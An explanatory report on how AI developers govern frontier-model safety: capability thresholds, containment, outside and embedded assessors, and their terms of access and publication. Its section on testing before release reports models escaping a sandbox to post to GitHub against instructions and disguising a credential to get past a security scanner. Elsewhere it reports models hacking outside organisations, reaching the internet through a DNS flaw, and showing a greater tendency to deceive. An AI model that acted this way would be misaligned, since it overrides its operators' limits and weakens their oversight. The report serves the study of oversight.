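# Working with AI companies on safety protocols and governance, and helping them coordinate on safety

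## How AI companies make safety decisions and where outsiders come in

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, usually called developers, decide largely for themselves whether a model is safe enough to keep training, use internally or sell. Since 2023 they have published rules for making those decisions, and outsiders have become more involved by testing models, criticising drafts of the rules, checking whether companies kept their promises and investigating accidents.

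Some of this now has a legal basis. OpenAI (2026) relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. But much of it remains voluntary, and outsiders usually get access because the developer has agreed to give it.

### The basic terms

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December (OpenAI, 2025). The idea came partly from METR, an outside nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. METR had prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers later adopted policies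 built on it.

Frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach that level.

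Other thresholds are harder to pin down. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress runs at twice its former rate and automation is a plausible cause. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgement, which is one good reason to want a second opinion.

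A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a limit on who has access, a filter on dangerous answers, software that monitors what the model does, or protection for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

In a risk report, a developer states how large a risk is and gives its reasons. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as something to build towards, because an AI model is harder to reason about than an aircraft or a reactor. External assessors are people outside a developer who examine its models, claims or conduct.

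### From training to release

Models at OpenAI pass through three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls for a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight.

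Nobody can be confident how a model will behave during training, so OpenAI contains it. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no live internet connection, while automated monitors follow its reasoning and actions. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The decision at this stage is whether to continue a run. OpenAI now thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

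OpenAI stopped training at least twice in 2026. The August pause came after its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level added to the urgency. The largest run did not restart until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement.

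Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. At OpenAI, staff can then give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Containment offers less protection at this stage, so reviewers have to assess how the model behaves and whether monitors would catch misbehavior. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic is adding a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future models.

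Before a release, OpenAI staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Under the process in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and rule on the plans that depend on it. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

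OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length the company's argument that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Crossing a risk threshold therefore doesn't rule out a release, but it changes what the developer has to show.

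Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for holding the model back but objected that a private company should not make that decision. The objection applies equally to Anthropic. At both companies, executives responsible for the product's success ordinarily make the final decision on its safety.

### Why a test just before release comes too late

Much outside testing developed to inform decisions about releasing a model. METR compares it to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can do harm before it is released. Thieves can steal the weights, and an employee can secretly misuse the model. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, and sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while staff rely on it. A test done after months of internal use comes too late to prevent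 such harm during those months.

METR also points out that a company can end the risks from public or internal use of a model by withdrawing access. But stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that did things the existing tests had not caught when a limited group of staff used it. In one exercise, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted the results to GitHub. In another task, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the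 program ran. Earlier models had tended to give up when they were blocked.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step on its own could look harmless. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low in severity. It then resumed limited access. Because the replay was small and the account is OpenAI's own, it is better evidence that the old tests had gaps than that the new ones have closed them.

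The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that testing has to include careful, limited use. That seems right, but it also strengthens METR's case. If failures first appear in internal use, they also first do damage there, and an assessor who first sees the model a week before release arrives too late. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, secure the weights earlier, disclose how they make decisions about unreleased models and protect whistleblowers better.

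Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Its risk reports now cover certain models that only its staff use, always including those it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports must also cover other internal models if Anthropic itself determines that they could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. A new biological risk alone would not require Anthropic to include an internal model.

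### What outsiders can offer

A company's staff know their model better than any outsider will, but they also chose the tests, have colleagues waiting for the launch, and see only one company's models from the inside. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help, which suit different problems.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests a model using its own methods. Before the release of GPT-5, several teams tested early versions for autonomy, deception and hacking skill. Some used versions without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning, which may show whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test.

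OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for testing whether an attacker could make gpt-oss dangerous by retraining it. Gpt-oss is a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Few people outside the large developers have the equipment and skills to attempt such retraining at full strength, so OpenAI ran the experiment and outsiders criticised it. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

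Expert probing relies on subject knowledge. Biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a model that never refuses requests and judged how much it would really help a novice.

The assessors themselves come from several kinds of institution:

- Nonprofit evaluators can compare developers and publish what they find. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It lives mostly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.
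- Academics bring deep knowledge of a field such as virology, and have careers that do not hang on a product launch.
- Consultancies and commercial testing firms can supply staff and an orderly procedure. That fits work like the roughly annual check Anthropic commissions on whether it followed its own process. Their weakness is that the company under review is also the client.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for their budgets and can draw on what the state knows about weapons and attackers. OpenAI works with both.

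Outsiders can also add risk. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company. Meta said a faulty setup during testing by the security firm Irregular had given the model internet access.

The newest arrangement is to embed outside assessors in the developer for a period. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed up four organisations in November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their first assignments concern models in training and internal use, the stages that release testing misses.

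### Why one developer's safety depends on its rivals

Safeguards take time and computing power, and a rival that skips them gets ahead. OpenAI estimates that its continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account in their frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, after revising its framework in April 2025, would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Anthropic changed more when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says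 it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that the public bears the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful developer stops while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is also easy to abuse, since any company can make it about any competitor. To limit this, Anthropic requires both its board and the Trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The company also promises to delay a highly capable model where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a good case for safety. Such promises are effective only when developers can see one another's safeguards,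 and an assessor that several of them trust is one of the few possible sources of that evidence.

Companies sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI has done so twice, and Anthropic put off training its next model, a decision its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay calling for the industry to slow down. These delays lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, so they are weak evidence that a developer would hold back long enough to fall behind its competitors.

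### Timeline

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework.
- April 2025: OpenAI revises its framework to take account of rivals' releases.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to meet its safety standards whatever rivals do.
- July 2026: OpenAI, and nine days later Anthropic, disclose that their models hacked outside organisations.
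- August 2026: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training.
- September 2026: OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four embedded assessors, and Anthropic postpones its next model's training to January.

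## Agreeing on the outsider's role, access and right to publish

The terms an assessor and a developer agree on before the work begins largely determine what the assessor can learn and how much of it the public hears. Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

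The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The difficulty is that details of how a company trains its models are both valuable secrets and some of the best evidence of whether the models are dangerous.

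### Role and scope

An adviser comments on a company's plans and leaves the decisions to the company. A contractor does a job the company has defined, such as testing a model's hacking skill. A reviewer judges a finished document, such as a risk report, while an embedded assessor examines the underlying evidence directly.

The public can easily mistake any of these for official oversight. METR once had to correct that impression. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic had been informal pilots, and that formal arrangements were still under discussion. It helps if both sides agree at the outset on a sentence they will use to describe the role.

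The contract should match that sentence. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release. The agreements call the assessor a "Supplier" and treat the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. Those terms are normal for a contractor, but they would leave a reviewer without control of the review.

Scope is harder to settle. A developer does not want strangers searching the whole company, while an assessor who may look only where the developer points will probably find what the developer expected. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, suggests a way through in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer states its safety claims, and the assessor tries to confirm or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four:

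- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence could show any of these claims to be false, so they are worth checking. But an assessor who checks agreed claims may have nothing to report about a danger that none of them covers.

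METR's agreement with OpenAI divides the decision differently. OpenAI chose the subject, its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Other assessors should ask for the same term, which places very little burden on a cooperative developer.

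### Access to models, records and staff

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every use, or staff may respond badly to an alert. An assessor therefore needs not only the model but also logs, internal documents and conversations with staff.

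In proposals published in October 2026, METR said outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, since an engineer is less likely to describe a problem when a manager is in the room.

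Developers worry about theft, customers' privacy and revealing how their models are designed, so they usually keep the work on their own premises and equipment and list what the assessor may not see. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it makes the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This promise is useful, but an assessor who has not seen a document will find it hard to tell why it was withheld.

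It also matters who selects the records. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that on their first two visits they worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They received a more complete set only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps. An assessor should ask from the start for the right to draw its own sample from the full logs.

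### Payment and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

Ottenheimer objected even to METR's free use of models, because the Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR could replace those credits, which were worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. But only OpenAI can give METR access to OpenAI's systems.

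Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but they acknowledged a similar pressure. They said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

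A commercial evaluator's other business may compromise its independence. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on a single AI developer, but a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the companies that make it, and a test of dependence does not detect that. Publishing the terms of the evaluation and any other business between the two firms would let readers judge Faculty's independence for themselves.

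Friendships can affect an outsider's independence as much as money can. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the independence rules for accountants. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

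Disclosure makes readers aware of the problem but doesn't remove it. How much that matters depends on the question. Friendship is unlikely to change the outsider's count of attacks a monitor missed, but it could easily soften their judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Keeping one company's secrets from another

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has an interest in how it handles confidential information. METR described its practice in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to a small internal group. It gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can run it or read its answers, and they work from a private copy of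 METR's code.

Much of the policy deals with small, accidental disclosures. The title of a calendar event can appear on a screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR does not have access to one model helps a listener work out which models it does have. A forecast on a public prediction market can also reveal inside knowledge.

METR has new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and it keeps a log of mistakes and near misses. Staff may make specific comparisons based on public information, such as which of two models did better on a test. They should avoid saying that no company is close to some ability, because the listener might guess what they have seen.

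At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects cannot see the work of METR's embedded team, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Such separation loses some of the benefit of having one assessor at several companies, because a researcher who has seen one developer fix a weakness may be unable to warn another that still has it.

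Developers also have to consider that attackers may break into the outsider's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. Ottenheimer, a harsh critic, puts the loss at roughly $600,000 over three weeks, during which nobody noticed. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR has since spent more on security, but a small nonprofit will struggle to match a large developer's protections, which is a practical reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines.

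### Publication and redaction

In 2025, OpenAI's standard contract required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can catch errors, but it also lets the company dispute the conclusions before anyone else reads them.

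By late 2026, the stronger agreements let developers redact parts of the text instead of requiring their approval of it. In the best version of this compromise, the assessor reads everything, the developer removes confidential passages, and the assessor tells the public whether the missing material matters. METR did this in October 2025 for an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It found that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that the reasons for them were, on balance, good enough. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again assessed the redactions, including their scope and the reasons for them.

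METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, states in one sentence that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust the company that made the redactions.

Apollo Research secured a related right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the 2025 contract terms, an assessor might have needed permission even for that.

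The timing of a report can be as contentious as its content. A report that describes a hole in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it, so OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the company's September principles for outside assessors. METR's October proposals called for timely publication. A contract can meet both aims by setting a maximum delay. Without that limit, a developer could hold back a report until its findings no longer affected any decision.

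### Disagreements and departures

Developers worry that when an engagement ends, people who know their secrets will go to a competitor. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods, which typically make people wait before they take a job that would create a conflict. In one of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, which the assessor had to protect for as long as they remained secret.

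Assessors have the opposite worry, that they will lose their access if they write a critical report. In an open letter in September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Transluce has at least secured a way to escalate disputes over access or redactions. It first raises them with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. An assessor would be wise to also ask for the right to announce that an engagement has ended early and to explain why.

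### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new system on 15 October 2026. It is developing three tiers of access, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
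3. Evaluators have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the first tier, with the task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic wants the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. That may be a sensible way to begin, but readers of a first-tier report can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsher one.

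Only METR has reached the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. Architectural details could sometimes matter, for example if a design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor.

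METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank cannot choose its examiner or ask one to leave. Gyges had argued in September that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The October terms give METR real freedom to publish but do not make it a regulator, and six people cannot follow everything at a large developer.

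### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, these assessors can use model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms for METR and Goodfire are vaguer.

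| Arrangement | Team | Duration | Contact with staff | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Own findings, with no company veto | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people | 4 months | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
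| METR at OpenAI | — | First phase covers one training run | — | Independent | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned in 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Own report, without results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as work proceeds | Confidential information |

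Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish a claim based only on a conversation with an employee. If an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can look for independent evidence, such as system logs, and publish what it finds. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it still can't publish what the engineer said.

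The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong about what happened. It also makes OpenAI accountable for the statements it confirms. But asking OpenAI to attest to a statement reveals that somebody talked, and in a small team OpenAI might easily guess who. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, the assessors must inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff may be especially cautious because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators.

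The four agreements differ considerably in how much independence they allow. Apollo has well-defined questions and can publish unwelcome answers, but it previously worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to stop models from scheming, so it may be judging the results of techniques it helped to examine. METR has freedom within the training run that OpenAI selected, but cannot say whether other runs went worse. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

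Transluce has been the most open about its conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a bigger limitation because failures often appear in those models first. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so a body with authority over OpenAI will see what the public can't.

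Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but its work should count as technical assistance rather than an outside check.

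### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. More than two may be able to talk to employees, since OpenAI says Transluce will have access to researchers who can provide context. But Transluce has also said that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

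The three dismissed researchers also saw a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, asking colleagues why this was necessary at all given that promise, and getting no good answer.

OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, which would have surveyed misaligned behaviour broadly. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. When Amodei made the pledge that Altman then matched, he listed this check first among the tasks of embedded evaluators.

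OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

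The agreements go further than a week of testing before a release, and OpenAI has let outsiders see material that developers used to keep private. But the lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse for offering less than Altman promised, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, when there was no standard either. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

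## Helping to write a safety framework and put it into practice

Every later test and review measures a developer against its own safety framework, so advice on the framework can matter more than advice given afterwards. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the basis of many later frameworks, outlines a framework in which a developer states which test findings would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models and what protections it needs until then. The developer also explains how it will catch early warning signs, whether it will pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can tell whether it has kept its commitments.

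METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because developers would stop only when tests revealed danger. That compromise depends on tests that catch real dangers without constantly raising false alarms, and METR admitted that the science was too new to guarantee them. It also expected voluntary policies to be insufficient, and edited its post a month later to clarify that it did not see them as a substitute for regulation.

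Twenty companies have since promised to publish a framework, sixteen of them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks METR counted in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
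| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies promise some form of accountability and expect to update their rules, but fewer commit to halting development. METR found no condition for doing so in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. It counts NVIDIA as having one, which is generous, since the passage it cites only mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

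The wording of safety frameworks can affect more than the companies that publish them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A company without a framework can start from the two example drafts in METR's *Published company policies*, one of which is for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. METR offers the drafts as illustrations and does not recommend copying them.

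### Naming the harm and describing the threshold

Drafting a framework starts with a threat model, which is a harm and a plausible way for a model to cause it. The most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, although only six of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed include the last. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere's concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory decisions.

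A good threat model also helps to identify the safeguards a developer needs. In METR's 2023 example, a chatbot walks would-be terrorists through laboratory procedures, so the developer has to prevent users from getting that help and prevent thieves from taking the weights and removing the restrictions. If the developer can't prevent users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing further models with the same ability until its security improves.

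The next step is to describe the capability threshold. The three best-known frameworks do this differently for biological weapons:

- OpenAI's version 2 sets its High level at meaningful help for a novice with basic relevant training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 asks whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios.
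- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks whether a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

The threshold should specify who gets the help, how much help counts and what the comparison is with. The comparison is easy to overlook. If a developer compares each new model with those already on the market, a series of small steps can add up to a dangerous ability without any one model crossing the threshold. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed date, 2021, for the comparison.

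Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026, is more specific than most. A model crosses it if the model lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Deciding whether a model can replace such a specialist still takes judgement, but experts who disagree would at least be answering the same question.

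Outside readers can help a lot with little effort by pointing out ambiguous wording. Anthropic's February 2026 policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are different because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic revised the text to specify the rate of improvement. An adviser can look for similar problems by giving several people the same hypothetical test results and asking each whether the model has crossed the threshold.

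### Setting the alarm early enough

If a test detects a dangerous ability only once the model has it, the developer has no time to install the safeguard. The developer therefore needs an alarm that triggers at a score below the threshold for that ability. The gap between the two scores is the warning margin.

Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 4 points a month, the developer tests monthly, and the safeguard takes three months to install. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alarm and nobody looks again for a month. It gains 4 points in that month and 12 more during installation, so the alarm must sit at least 16 points below the threshold. In general:

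Warning margin = monthly rise in score × (months between tests + months to install the safeguard)

If the threshold is 80, the alarm should be set at 64 or lower. A model that scores 63.9 on 1 March does not set it off. On 1 April the model scores 67.9, which triggers the alarm, and installation of the safeguard begins. The safeguard is ready on 1 July, when the score is 79.9.

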